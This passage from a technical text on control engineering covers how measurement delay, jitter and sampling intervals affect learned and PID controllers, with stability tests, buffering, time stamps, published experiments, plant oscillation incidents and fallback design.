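A delay that changes quickly can make a loop unstable even if it never exceeds the delay margin. Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004), in *The Jitter Margin and Its Application*, define the jitter margin as the largest range over which the delay may vary, in any pattern, without making the loop unstable. In one of their examples, a PID controller that runs every 10 milliseconds tolerates a constant delay of 7.8 milliseconds, but their test guarantees stability under a varying delay only if it stays between 0 and 3.7 milliseconds. A delay that varies between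 0 and 7 milliseconds is therefore outside the guarantee, even though it never reaches the constant limit.

The test compares two quantities at every frequency. A delay that varies by up to J seconds can distort a wave of frequency ω by roughly ωJ times its height. The closed loop then passes on a fraction |T(ω)| of that distortion. If

|T(ω)| · ω · J < 1

at every frequency, the distortions die out. This is the continuous form of the test, and Cervin and colleagues use a version for sampled controllers. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. Their version assumes regular sampling, and Cervin extends it to cases where the sampling times vary too.

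For the heater, the test guarantees stability with up to 16.3 seconds of variation on top of its dead time. A sharper result is available because the heater has a simple form. When a variable moves at a rate proportional to a delayed error, the loop is stable under any variation in delay if the constant of proportionality times the longest delay is below 1.5, compared with π/2, or 1.57, for a constant delay. The heater can therefore tolerate any pattern of added measurement delay up to 26 seconds, almost as much as the 27.8 seconds it tolerates when the added delay is constant. The longest delay matters much more than its variability for the heater, whereas variation may halve the margin in the PID example.

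In both cases, the average is the wrong figure to design for. Cervin and colleagues also designed a controller for a constant delay of 5 milliseconds that tolerated a constant delay of 15.5 milliseconds and up to 7.1 milliseconds of variation, both about twice the PID controller's limits. For a smooth neural network, the guarantee, like the delay margin, holds only for small deviations around an operating point.

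### A five-minute analyser and a 30-second policy

Different refresh rates cause the largest errors when a policy changes the valve in increments. Suppose an analyser measures product composition every 5 minutes and the policy runs every 30 seconds. Like the incremental policy for the fast process, this policy learned with fresh readings at every step and corrects half the error each time. For simplicity, assume the process responds fully within 30 seconds.

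The policy acts ten times on each measurement and corrects half the error each time, so in total it corrects five times the error. If the composition is 1% too high, it will be 4% too low at the next analysis and 16% too high at the one after that. A policy that corrects a fraction a of the error per call is stable only if 10a is below 2, so a must be below 0.2. With a chromatograph, each result is already 5 minutes old when it appears, which lowers the limit to 0.1.

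The table shows the error remaining with such a chromatograph, as a percentage of an upset that occurs just before the analyser samples at time zero. The analyser gives the result at 5 minutes.

| Repair | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −400 | −900 | 1,100 |
| Act only on new data | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 |
| Divide each increment by ten | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 |
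| Use the measurement's age and past actions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting only on new data and dividing the increments by ten give the same errors at these times, but they behave differently when the analyser fails. With scaled increments, the policy keeps acting on the last result, and after an hour it has moved the valve six times as far as needed to remove the measured error. McMillan's *Why You Should Use an Enhanced PID for At-Line and Off-Line Analyzers* describes the same fault in ordinary PID control, where the output ramps toward its limit when an analyser stops updating. A policy that waits for new data leaves the valve where it is. The advantage of scaling is that it moves the valve gradually, although a tenth of an increment may be too small for a sticky valve to follow.

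The third repair gives the policy the age of the measurement and the actions sent since the analyser took the sample, as in the augmented state. Between analyses, the policy can subtract the corrections it has already made, so each new action halves the remaining error, and after ten actions only 0.1% is left. The input must include the last 19 actions, because a result is 9.5 minutes old just before its replacement arrives. The simulator used for training must also include the analyser's cycle. In this example, the policy remains stable as long as the valve's true effect is less than twice the effect it learned.

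Age alone would help less, because the policy couldn't tell how much correction it had already sent.

Industrial PID controllers use a more developed form of the first repair. The enhanced PID that McMillan describes holds its output between analyses unless the setpoint or a feedforward signal changes. If the process responds almost completely within one update interval, he allows a gain large enough to remove the whole error in one correction. This gain works when each result already reflects the previous correction. If the result is one cycle old, the same gain would make the composition oscillate indefinitely, for the same reason as in the tank with one step of delay.

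Blevins and Peterson's *How to Use Wireless for Control* reports tests of Emerson's version, PIDPlus, in a flow laboratory. A battery-powered transmitter sent readings every 8 or 16 seconds, and the controller kept the tuning chosen for a wired sensor. The loop remained stable, and the valve moved 47 times less often than with the wired transmitter. Both engineers worked for Emerson, and the tests involved no learned policy.

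Waiting for new data is harder for a policy with several inputs. If it also reads temperature and flow every 30 seconds, waiting for the analyser would waste nine out of ten of those readings. A designer can instead use one controller to adjust a temperature setpoint after each analysis and a faster one to hold the temperature there. McMillan notes that plants usually use composition controllers this way.

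### Time stamps and old messages

To act only on new data, the program has to detect it, most reliably from a time stamp supplied by the sensor. Blevins and Peterson report that some control systems check for a change in the value instead. They warn against filtering the signal in that case, because the filter's output keeps changing between updates. Checking for a change also misses a new result that equals the old one.

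Time stamps also correct slopes. If a temperature rises by 0.1 °C per second and the sensor refreshes every 8 seconds, a policy that runs every second calculates seven slopes of zero and then one of 0.8 °C per second. Emerson's *Key Features of the DeltaV PID Function Block* (2022) explains that PIDPlus avoids this by spreading the change over the time since the last update. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (Deng and Yang, 2026) describes how such jumps make a remotely controlled robot arm chatter. To prevent this, Deng and Yang use a recurrent network that estimates the present position between messages and restarts its estimate from each new message.

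When messages arrive out of order, the receiver can compare time stamps and discard any message older than the newest one it has. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) apply this rule to both measurements and actions in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*. They also describe how to measure the total delay without synchronised clocks. Each action carries the time the controller began computing it, and each measurement carries the time stamp of the last action applied before the sensor took the reading. When the measurement reaches the controller, the controller compares that stamp with its own clock.

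Time stamps can also improve an existing controller. *Jitter Compensation in Digital Control Systems* (Lincoln, 2002) describes an add-on that uses them to correct for varying delays without a full process model.

Holding the last value is a sensible default for a short gap, but it needs a time limit. Blevins and Peterson call for logic that switches a standard PID loop on a wireless signal to manual when communication fails, because the accumulated error would otherwise keep driving the output. An incremental policy needs the same protection.

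### Learning with measured delays

Ramstedt and colleagues also developed Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm for random delays. Its policy receives the latest measurement, a fixed number of past actions, and the current delays in measurement and action.

The algorithm uses the delay to learn more from recorded data. Earlier versions of the policy chose the recorded actions, which normally makes long sequences of rewards misleading. But if the total delay is five steps, an action can't affect the measurements that arrive in the next few steps. The algorithm can therefore replace the recorded actions in those steps with the ones the current policy would choose, and the recorded measurements and rewards remain correct. It can then judge a decision by several real rewards in a row.

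The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated walking robots, using delays recorded over Wi-Fi between a computer and a flying robot. Most delays were below 60 milliseconds, but a few reached a second. The algorithm clearly outperformed a standard algorithm that received the same inputs, although neither could control a four-legged robot. Very late messages had little effect because newer ones had nearly always replaced them.

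### Making every delay equally long

A simpler way to handle varying latency is to hold each measurement in a buffer until it reaches a fixed age, so that the policy's delay is always the same. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* sets this age to the longest possible delay. Any method for constant delays then works without changes, and one trained with the buffer performed almost the same as it did under a truly constant delay.

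The drawback is that the data are older. The next table gives the average age of the measurement in use, assuming that every delay from one step to the maximum is equally likely and that message delays are independent.

| Longest delay (steps) | Newest reading, older ones discarded | Readings in order, waiting for missing ones | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
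| 20 | 5.3 | 15.7 | 20 |

A buffer adds little to the age of readings if the policy must process them in order anyway. If the policy could instead use only the newest reading, adding a buffer can nearly quadruple the age of the data it acts on.

In tests on six simulated robots, the buffered policy still did much better than Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic. On a scale where 1 is the score of a standard policy without delay, the buffered policy averaged 0.91, 0.81 and 0.48 for maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, while Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic averaged 0.63, 0.26 and 0.03. The buffer may not explain the whole difference, because the two policies used different learning algorithms and the buffered policy's critic learned from the undelayed state, which was a large advantage in Wang and colleagues' tests. The study's delay model also required policies to use readings in order, which hides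 much of the buffer's disadvantage.

Buffering helps when the loop has delay margin to spare and variation in the delay is a greater danger than added delay. For the PID controller of Cervin and colleagues, a delay that varies between 0 and 6 milliseconds is outside the guaranteed range, but a constant delay of 6 milliseconds is within the margin of 7.8 milliseconds. For the heater, turning a latency of 1 to 6 seconds into a constant 6 seconds would use little of the margin and would let the policy train with a single delay. A fast flow loop with a margin of about 2 seconds could not tolerate that delay.

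*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* suggests setting the buffer length to a cutoff that most messages meet and filling any gap with the previous measurement. The longest delay is a poor choice of buffer length if one message in a thousand takes a minute. The right cutoff depends on how the delays vary, so an engineer should record them on the plant network first.

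### Training with the network in the loop

In *CALF*, Purves and Liò (2026) use a form of delay-randomised training that exposes the policy to network faults. The policy and the simulated process run as separate programs, and a third program between them drops some messages and delays the rest by random amounts. The learning algorithm doesn't change. After training, the researchers moved the simulated process to a Raspberry Pi single-board computer and connected it by Ethernet or Wi-Fi to the policy on a desktop computer.

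The experiment compared three kinds of training: without delay, with a constant delay of 50 milliseconds, and with a full network model that had an average delay of 30 milliseconds, a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and 2% message loss. The table shows how many of a possible 500 steps the policies kept a pole balanced, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | No network | Ethernet (2 ms) | Normal Wi-Fi (30 ± 10 ms, 2% loss) | Degraded Wi-Fi (80 ± 40 ms, 10% loss) |
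|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Constant delay | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Full network model | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

Training with the full model worsened performance by 19 steps under perfect conditions but improved it by 286 steps on degraded Wi-Fi. In a second task, where the policy had to find a key and open a door in a grid, the success rate on degraded Wi-Fi rose from 44% to 74%.

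Purves and Liò conclude that jitter and message loss do more harm than constant latency, but their evidence for this ranking is weaker. In a separate comparison on degraded Wi-Fi, policies trained with only a constant delay, only random delays or only message loss scored 275, 315 and 308, respectively. But the constant-delay policy, trained at 50 milliseconds, scored 218 in the main experiment and 275 in this one, a larger difference than any between the three policies. The random delays also averaged about 16 milliseconds, so that training included some latency as well as jitter.

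The Ethernet result is also odd, because the policy trained without delay lost over 200 steps on a 2-millisecond connection but did slightly better, at 310, in a simulation of normal Wi-Fi. Moving the process to another computer probably changed the timing in ways that the listed latency doesn't capture, which is a good reason to test a policy on the actual equipment.

The pole needs a decision about every 20 milliseconds, so degraded Wi-Fi delayed its signals by about four steps. The same delay would be negligible for a policy that acts every 10 seconds. For that policy, an equivalent delay would be 40 seconds, varying by 20 seconds, and would be more likely to come from an analyser or an overloaded data server than from Wi-Fi.

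### Policies that choose their own sampling times

Some learned policies determine when to act as well as what to do. *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024) describes a policy that outputs a force and how long to apply it. The reward penalises the number of decisions and the time taken to finish the task. The policy also receives the duration of its previous action, which helps it account for what has happened since. The test was a simple simulation of an object moving around an obstacle.

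*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety layer to a learned policy that chooses one of eight intervals to wait before its next decision. The layer predicts the system's state at the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted state crosses a limit, a conventional controller takes over at the shortest interval. On a simulated cart-pole, the policy waited 0.308 seconds between decisions on average, compared with 0.212 seconds for a conventional rule that also adapts its timing. A conventional controller with a fixed interval close to the policy's average soon failed.

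Haroon and colleagues take this failure as proof that adaptive timing made the long intervals safe. But the learned policy's average interval was 96% of the longest allowed, so it was running at nearly a fixed rate. The conventional controller used gains calculated for continuous control. A controller designed for the longer interval might have worked, as one did in Wittenmark and colleagues' disk-drive example.

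These policies don't address network jitter, because they rely on the length of each action being known in advance. If a message arrives late, the old action stays in force longer than the safety layer's prediction covers. On such a network, the layer should predict over the chosen interval plus the longest delay the engineer expects.

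## Delay and sampling-rate tests and the oscillations they found

Calculated delay and jitter margins don't account for valve limits, large upsets and many effects of an irregular connection, so an engineer should also test the policy with the timing it will have on the plant. Testing should start in a simulator, because the test continues until control fails.

### A timing test step by step

1. Log the real connection. Run the policy beside the plant, with its actions going to an unused tag in the DCS. For every decision, record when the sensor took the reading, when the policy received it, when the action left and when the DCS picked it up. Keep the individual records in order, because an average hides bursts of late messages.
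2. Put this timing into the simulator. Its time step must be much shorter than the control interval, or every delay becomes a whole number of intervals. As a check, run the plant's existing PID controller in the simulator and compare its response with the plant's.
3. Add constant delay in growing amounts until control fails. At each delay, try a small upset and a large one, since the tank showed that a loop can settle after one and cycle after the other.
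4. Go back to the recorded delay and make the control interval shorter, then longer.
5. Go back to the normal interval and add jitter and message loss, keeping the average delay the same. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of jitter with that of a longer delay.
6. Combine the worst delay, interval and jitter that can occur together.
7. Repeat a few runs with the real control hardware and network connected to the simulated process.

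The combined run matters because a controller can pass each test separately and still fail when the tests are combined. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze policies after training and then changed the simulated robots the policies controlled. On a hopping robot, latency alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a robot that reacts late falls over. Combining latency with changes in the robot's physics and actuators reduced the score more than any single change did.

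For the last step, *Stability Analysis and HIL Validation of PV Park Voltage Control* describes a bench test from solar power that can serve as an example. The test connects two hardware-in-the-loop devices, which run a simulated plant in real time, through a network emulator that imitates communication delay. The controller is conventional, but the same setup would suit a learned policy.

If a safety layer can overrule the policy, the test should count how often it does. Haroon and colleagues fixed the control interval of a simulated pendulum at 0.40 seconds and found that the safety layer stepped in on 80.6% of steps, so the conventional controller behind that layer was controlling the pendulum most of the time. Recording only whether the pendulum stayed up would have made the policy look responsible for the result.

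### What to record

| Measure | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Peak ratio | Height of a peak divided by the previous peak on the same side | Below 1 the oscillation fades, above 1 it grows |
| Period | Time between peaks on the same side | Helps to identify the cause |
| Valve travel | Sum of all valve movements, ignoring direction | Shows wear, and cycling too small to notice in the temperature |
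| Integrated absolute error | Sum of the error's size times the time step | Combines the size and duration of deviations |

The last measure has to ignore the error's sign, because otherwise swings above and below the setpoint cancel. When a stable PI loop recovers from a lasting disturbance, the plain integral of the error equals the required valve movement times τ_I/K_c, whatever the delay. For the heater and a disturbance that takes 1% of valve travel to correct, this integral is 44 °C·seconds both with no added delay and with 20 seconds of added delay, even though the longer delay makes the temperature swing for several minutes.

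Slow recording can hide an oscillation. Purcell, Wold and colleagues, in *Inverter-Based Resource (IBR), Oscillations, and Grid Reliability*, describe a voltage oscillation that made lights flicker for nearly two hours in the network of Dominion Energy, a US utility. The utility's ordinary monitoring system scanned so slowly that it drastically underestimated the size of the swings. Ten readings per expected oscillation period is a reasonable minimum.

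### Reading the period

An oscillation sustains itself when the delay and the loop's other lags together shift a wave by half a cycle. If the process and controller contribute φ degrees and the total loop delay θ contributes the rest, the period is

P = 360 · θ / (180 − φ)

When φ is 90 degrees, as in the heater loop and the switching tank, this gives a period of four times the total loop delay. The tank policy without memory also fits, since its delay is one and a half steps, including the hold, and its cycle lasts six steps. Additional lags or strong integral action lengthen the period beyond four delays, and a fast process under mainly proportional control can shorten it toward two.

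A sticking valve also produces a regular cycle, but its period depends on the delay in a different way. Suppose a fast process has a total loop delay of 10 seconds and a controller that corrects 5% of the error every second. Without sticking, this loop would remain stable with a delay of up to about 31 seconds. If the valve sticks slightly too far open, the controller lowers its output until the valve jumps to a position equally far on the closed side. The controller keeps acting on the old error for 10 seconds and needs another 10 to undo those changes. It then takes 40 seconds to build up enough change for the next jump. Each half-cycle therefore lasts 60 seconds, and the full period is 120 seconds.

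For delay to cause a 120-second cycle in this loop, the total delay would have to be about 30 seconds. The timing log recorded 10 seconds, so delay did not cause the cycle. The period alone would not have been enough to rule it out.

Three trials on the running loop help to confirm the cause.

| Trial | Too much delay | Sticking valve | Outside disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the valve still | Oscillation stops | Oscillation stops | Oscillation continues |
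| Halve the controller's corrections | Fades | Continues more slowly (200 s in the example) | Continues with the same period |
| Compare valve position with controller output | Valve follows smoothly | Valve stays put, then jumps | Valve follows smoothly |

Halving the corrections also stops oscillation in a loop whose gain is too high. The period then matches the normal delay, whereas with a timing fault it matches a longer delay. Purcell and colleagues describe a solar plant that kept overcorrecting its voltage for seven minutes after a switching operation had weakened its connection to the grid. Lowering the voltage controller's gain fixed the problem.

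Stopping one controller doesn't prove that it was at fault, either. In another of the utility's cases, several solar plants oscillated together, and the swings ended when one of them left voltage control mode. The engineers eventually found that all the controllers had caused the swings by interacting, because each was tuned without accounting for its neighbours.

### Searching for the delay limit

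Testing every possible delay takes a long time, so Turchetta and colleagues used a binary search. In each experiment, they reset the system near its equilibrium, fed the controller measurements that were d seconds old, and checked whether the system stayed stable. If it did, they tried a longer delay next, and if not, a shorter one. Searching m candidate delays this way took only about log₂ m experiments.

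No finite experiment can prove stability, so the study used a practical criterion instead, testing it on a simulated Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. Each run lasted 5 seconds, and during the last second the arm had to stay within 8 degrees and the pendulum within 4 degrees of their targets. A delay counted as tolerable if five independent runs passed. Longer simulations later showed that some controllers had passed by mistake.

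For the heater, a search between 0 and 64 seconds of added delay would try 32 seconds (fail), 16 (pass), 24 (pass), 28 (fail) and 26 (pass), placing the margin between 26 and 28 seconds. The true value is 27.8. But at 28 seconds each peak is only about 1% higher than the last, and an hour contains 22 cycles, so the swings would grow by less than 30% in that time. A pass criterion based on a fixed temperature band could easily pass the 28-second delay, so the peak ratio is the better test near the limit.

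Binary search also assumes that a longer delay is always worse. That is usually true, but some lightly damped processes become unstable at one delay and stable again at a longer one. A coarse sweep of the delays below the apparent limit helps avoid missing such an unstable range.

Turchetta and colleagues then used the margin during training. They searched for controllers with both a high reward and a large margin using Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses each new trial from a statistical model of earlier results. One version used the delay margin, and another used the lower gain margin, which is how far the controller's actions can shrink before the loop becomes unstable. They trained five controllers by each method in simulation and ran each one five times on the real pendulum.

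| Training objective | Failed runs, standard pendulum | Failed runs, 2 g added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Reward and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% |

Selecting for delay margin helped on hardware, but selecting for gain margin helped much more. The researchers suggest that gain margin estimates were less noisy. They did not add delay on the real pendulum, so the experiment can't show how accurately the simulated delay margin predicted the real one.

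### A delay sweep on a simulated valve loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (November 2026), by Moh Kamalul Wafi, presents the most direct test on a slow process, using simulations first made for a 2024 conference paper. The process has a gain of 3.8 and a time constant of 156 seconds, and its valve sticks until the command has moved far enough from the valve's position. Wafi trained a policy without delay using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The reward was 10 when the error was at most 0.1 and 1/error for larger errors, with no penalty for moving the valve.

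Wafi then held the policy fixed and ran it with dead times from 5 to 300 seconds, alongside a PID controller and a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which uses constant gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and actions. The table also gives the ν-gap between each delayed process and the stable process without delay. The ν-gap is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how differently two linear processes behave under feedback. The unstable process is the same model with one sign changed, so that its output grows without limit if nothing controls it.

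| Dead time (s) | Share of time constant | ν-gap, stable process | ν-gap, unstable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 16% | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 150 | 96% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 192% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On the stable process, the policy worked at dead times below about 20 seconds and did worse at longer ones. This limit is approximate because the sweep tested no dead times between 10 and 25 seconds. The PID and LQR controllers also did worse as the dead time grew, and both diverged at 300 seconds. On the unstable process, the policy already did worse at 10 seconds than it had on the stable one, as expected, since it had not been trained on the unstable process.

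The ν-gap did not show how much dead time the policy could tolerate. The conference paper gave a robustness figure of 0.79. For the stable process, the ν-gap would reach that value between 50 and 100 seconds of dead time, well beyond the point where the policy's control began to deteriorate. Wafi rightly declines to treat the figure as the policy's margin, because the ν-gap test needs the margin of a specific linear controller.

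A dead-time limit near 20 seconds would be normal for an aggressive controller. With 20 seconds of dead time, proportional control of this process becomes unstable at a gain of 3.4, while the SIMC rule recommends a gain of 1.0. A reward that rises steeply close to the setpoint and ignores valve movement would favour such aggressive control. This explanation is a guess, because the study reports response curves but no peak ratios, periods or valve travel. Without these, a reader can't distinguish oscillation caused by delay from cycling caused by the sticking valve.

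### Delay in a simulated microgrid

*Enhancing PI control in microgrids using machine-learning techniques* (Abo-Elkhair, Abu-Elanien and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter delays. The simulated microgrid is a small power network that uses inverters to connect solar panels, a wind turbine and a battery to the loads. One PI controller had fixed gains. A neural network adjusted the second controller's gain during operation, and a reinforcement-learning agent adjusted the third's. The table gives total harmonic distortion, the deviation of the voltage from a pure sine wave, with the relative increase in brackets.

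| Delay | Fixed PI | PI with neural network | PI with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.99% | 0.58% | 0.43% |
| 150 µs, sensor | 17.8% (+5%) | 0.67% (+16%) | 0.47% (+9%) |
| 500 µs, combined | 18.5% (+9%) | 0.73% (+26%) | 0.52% (+21%) |
| 2 ms, communication | 19.2% (+13%) | 0.84% (+45%) | 0.56% (+30%) |

Both learned versions remained far better than the fixed controller at every delay, but delay reduced their performance by a larger percentage. A 2-millisecond delay lengthened settling time by 19% for the fixed controller (from 3.2 to 3.8 seconds), by 47% with the neural network and by 30% with reinforcement learning. A 5-millisecond delay more than doubled distortion with the neural network and raised it by 65% with reinforcement learning.

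Percentages overstate the loss here because the learned versions started from such low values. In absolute terms, the 2-millisecond delay added 2.2 percentage points of distortion to the fixed controller and less than 0.3 to either of the others. But the fixed controller is a weak baseline. Even without delay, its distortion was over three times the 5% limit the study cites, and in another test of the healthy microgrid the study reports about 2.5% for PI control. Abo-Elkhair and colleagues therefore show that a learned adjustment can tolerate some delay, but they don't show how it compares with a well-tuned fixed controller.

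### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane let a learned controller run the chilled-water plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In each three-month trial, the learned controller alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

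Several design choices made timing easy to handle. The controller acted every 5 minutes and wrote setpoints and on/off commands, while conventional loops handled the fast control. It also learned directly from the plants' own records, at the same 5-minute interval, so its training data included the real dead times and sensor lags that a simulator might have left out.

Computing time was still a problem because the controller chose actions by scoring candidates and had to finish within one minute to act on fresh readings. A coarse grid without constraints would have contained about 10 million candidates, so the team discarded forbidden combinations early and capped the number at 100,000. Slow effects were also difficult to handle. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the team gave that decision to separate rules and let the network look only 15 minutes ahead.

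The trials by Luo and colleagues show that a learned controller can run a real cooling plant at a long, fixed control interval. They did not vary the delay or the interval, and they measured energy use and constraint violations but not oscillation. Their results therefore give no delay margin and little evidence about how a policy that moves a valve every second would behave.

### Are learned controllers more fragile?

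In Wafi's delay sweep, the learned policy struggled beyond 20 seconds, while the PID and LQR controllers diverged only at 300 seconds. These figures don't confirm the common objection that learned controllers tolerate less delay than conventional ones, because the first marks a decline in performance and the second marks divergence. The conventional controllers' performance had also declined.

The comparison also assumes that all the controllers were designed for the same delay. The policy was designed for none, and Wafi does not explain how he tuned the other two, though their tuning could decide the result. The next table shows the SIMC rule applied to the same process, ignoring the sticking valve.

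| PI controller tuned for a dead time of | Unstable from a total dead time of |
|---|---|
| 2.5 s (the original benchmark) | 6.6 s |
| 20 s | 63 s |
| 50 s | 157 s |
| 100 s | 314 s |

A PI controller tuned tightly for the benchmark's dead time would have failed before the policy did, while one tuned for a dead time of 100 seconds would not have failed at any point in the sweep but would have been slow when the dead time was short. As Wafi cautions, the sweep therefore compares one policy with two particular sets of gains.

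Learned controllers can be fragile even without a neural network. Turchetta and colleagues trained linear pendulum controllers with just four gains, and the ones trained for reward alone still failed in 80% of hardware runs. Optimising any controller in a simulator without penalising small margins can produce this result. The SIMC rule for tuning PI controllers provides a margin by default because it includes the dead time.

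A high score without delay doesn't guarantee tolerance of delay either. In a humanoid walking task, Chen and colleagues found that the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of the time when their actions arrived late. Their benchmark contains no conventional controller, so it can't show whether learned or conventional controllers are more fragile. Learned controllers did outperform conventional ones at long sampling intervals when researchers trained them for the timing they tested, as in the bioreactor study, where the agent was retrained for every interval.

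A narrower form of the objection holds. A policy trained without delay has an unknown margin, and retraining it is harder than retuning a PI controller. It is not known whether a policy trained for the right delay is still more fragile than a PI controller. To find out, researchers would have to design both for the same total delay and sampling interval, match their integrated error under normal conditions, and then test both in the same sweep.

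### Incidents on live plants

No public report appears to describe a learned controller that oscillated on a live plant because of its timing, but conventional controllers have done so. *Solar PV and BESS Plant-Level Voltage Control and Interactions* (Fan, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 100-megawatt wind plant in California whose reactive power, which plants adjust to control voltage, swung over a range of 65 megavars in 2020. Each swing lasted about two minutes, and a neighbouring plant oscillated against it. The operator found that a faulty meter was delivering its measurements late. If the rule of four delays applied, the total loop delay would have been about 30 seconds.

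The same researchers reproduced oscillations on real equipment, a 1-megawatt battery and a 430-kilowatt solar plant. Commands took 16 milliseconds to reach the battery and 400 milliseconds to reach the solar plant. With moderate controller gains, no oscillation was visible. When the researchers doubled both gains, the two plants oscillated against each other with a period of two seconds. A stronger grid connection stopped the oscillation. The delays were the same in all three cases, so in these tests delay caused oscillation only when the loop gain was high.

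Other reports from solar plants also link oscillations to delay. *Analysis of 0.1-Hz Var Oscillations in Solar Photovoltaic Power Plants* names communication delay between the plant controller and the inverters as one of three causes of oscillations with a ten-second period that appear only at high output. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) describe a 75-megawatt solar plant whose voltage swung by 3% in each direction for about 100 seconds after a line outage, until the line returned to service. *Synchrophasor data driven investigation of real world unstable controller dynamics* (2026) lists what appears to be this event as a case of controller delay. *Impact of Power Plant Controller on Voltage Oscillations in RE complex* (2025) traces such delays to communication, slow meters and the rate at which inverters poll for commands.

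These incidents show that late data can destabilise real plants under ordinary control, and the same physics would apply to a learned policy in the same loop. The lack of such reports about learned controllers is weak evidence that they are safe. Few of them run on live plants, and those that do often update setpoints slowly, as in the two buildings. Operators can switch off a malfunctioning controller before anyone investigates, and companies have little reason to publish what happened. Slow recording may also hide oscillations. At one of Dominion's solar plants, an alarm revealed swings at sunrise in autumn 2022, and older data then showed that similar swings had been occurring since 2020.

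### From measured timing to an acceptance limit

An acceptance limit should require good control, not just stability. One simple criterion is that each peak must be no higher than a quarter of the one before. The heater loop meets this criterion with up to 13.7 seconds of added delay, about half its delay margin. To allow for errors in the model, an engineer might halve this limit to 6.9 seconds. The factor of two is a judgement, slightly stricter than the usual minimum gain margin of 1.7. If the plant's logged delays exceed the training delay by up to 6.4 seconds, the controller narrowly passes.

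The heater loop must also meet the quarter-height criterion at its most sensitive operating point, where the valve has twice its normal effect. There, it meets the criterion only up to 0.4 seconds of added delay. If the delay is longer, the options are a gentler policy or a faster connection.

A log can't establish the worst-case delay. A week of readings at one per second contains 604,800 messages. If none was later than 6.4 seconds, and if late messages were independent, the engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in about 200,000 would be later than that. That could still mean one every two or three days, and the bound is less reliable on real networks, where late messages come in bursts. The control system therefore needs a plan for data that arrive later than anything in the log.

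Every action should carry the time stamp of the measurement behind it, and the DCS should compare that stamp with the present time. The DCS should do this check because the outside computer may have failed. A heartbeat signal shows only that the policy's computer is running, and a policy can keep sending actions while its inputs are frozen. Each input also needs its own age limit, since 45 minutes is normal for a chromatograph but not for a thermocouple.

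For the heater, the DCS could stop accepting actions once the temperature behind them is 6.9 seconds older than in training, and hold the valve where it is. How long it may hold depends on the disturbances. Suppose the largest likely disturbance is worth 1% of valve travel and the temperature may deviate by 1 °C. The deviation reaches 1 °C after

55 · ln(1.7 / 0.7) = 49 seconds

A conventional controller's first correction takes the 13-second dead time to show in the temperature, so the controller should take over no later than 36 seconds after the last good reading. It should start from the current valve position to avoid a jump. This works when the connection to the policy has failed but the DCS still receives the temperature. If the sensor has stopped, a PID controller would have no temperature reading either, and the loop should go to manual with an alarm.

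Luo and colleagues built a similar fallback. Their system filled short gaps with earlier readings from a configurable look-back period, though they do not say how long it was. Control went back to the rule-based system if the learned controller produced no action or violated a constraint by more than the tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the learned controller off by hand. An operator then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. A manual restart is sensible for timing faults too. Without it, a connection that fails every few minutes would make the loop alternate between two controllers, which can be unstable even when each controller is stable alone.

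Checking data age won't detect every fault, because a coated sensor or a sticking valve slows the loop without making any time stamp older. For these faults, the DCS can monitor for growing oscillations instead, and hand over to the conventional controller after, say, three successive peaks that each exceed the last.

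## Training with randomised delays

A timing test measures the delay at which a policy fails. Delay-randomised training is intended to raise that limit before the policy reaches the plant. It randomly varies the simulator's delay, control interval or jitter within a chosen range. Roboticists have used the method since at least 2017, and a 2024 study applied it to phosphorus removal, a slow process.

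### The algorithm

If a policy acts on Morgan's temperature loop every 10 seconds through a data server, a simulator with 20 seconds of dead time and a 10-second step leaves out about 3 seconds of delay on average and 6.4 seconds at worst.

1. Choose the ranges. If the engineer trusts the fitted dead time to within 4 seconds, it can vary from 16 to 24 seconds. The missing latency can vary from 0 to 8 seconds, which leaves some room above the worst case.
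2. Run the simulated process on a 1-second clock, so that delays need not be whole control intervals.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a dead time and a typical latency, and keep both until the episode ends.
4. At each decision, add a random amount of jitter and occasionally drop a message.
5. Impose the delays with two buffers. One holds each measurement until its delay has passed, and the other does the same for each action. If nothing new comes out, the policy keeps the old measurement and the process keeps the old action.
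6. Show the policy the newest measurement that has left the buffer, the age of that measurement, and the past actions that may not have taken effect yet. The longest delay here is 32 seconds, so the list needs four actions.
7. Show the critic the true present state and the delays drawn for the episode. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* splits the two networks in this way, with an undelayed critic and a delayed actor.
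8. Compute the reward from the true temperature, update both networks and start the next episode with new delays.

The policy that comes out maximises an average over delays:

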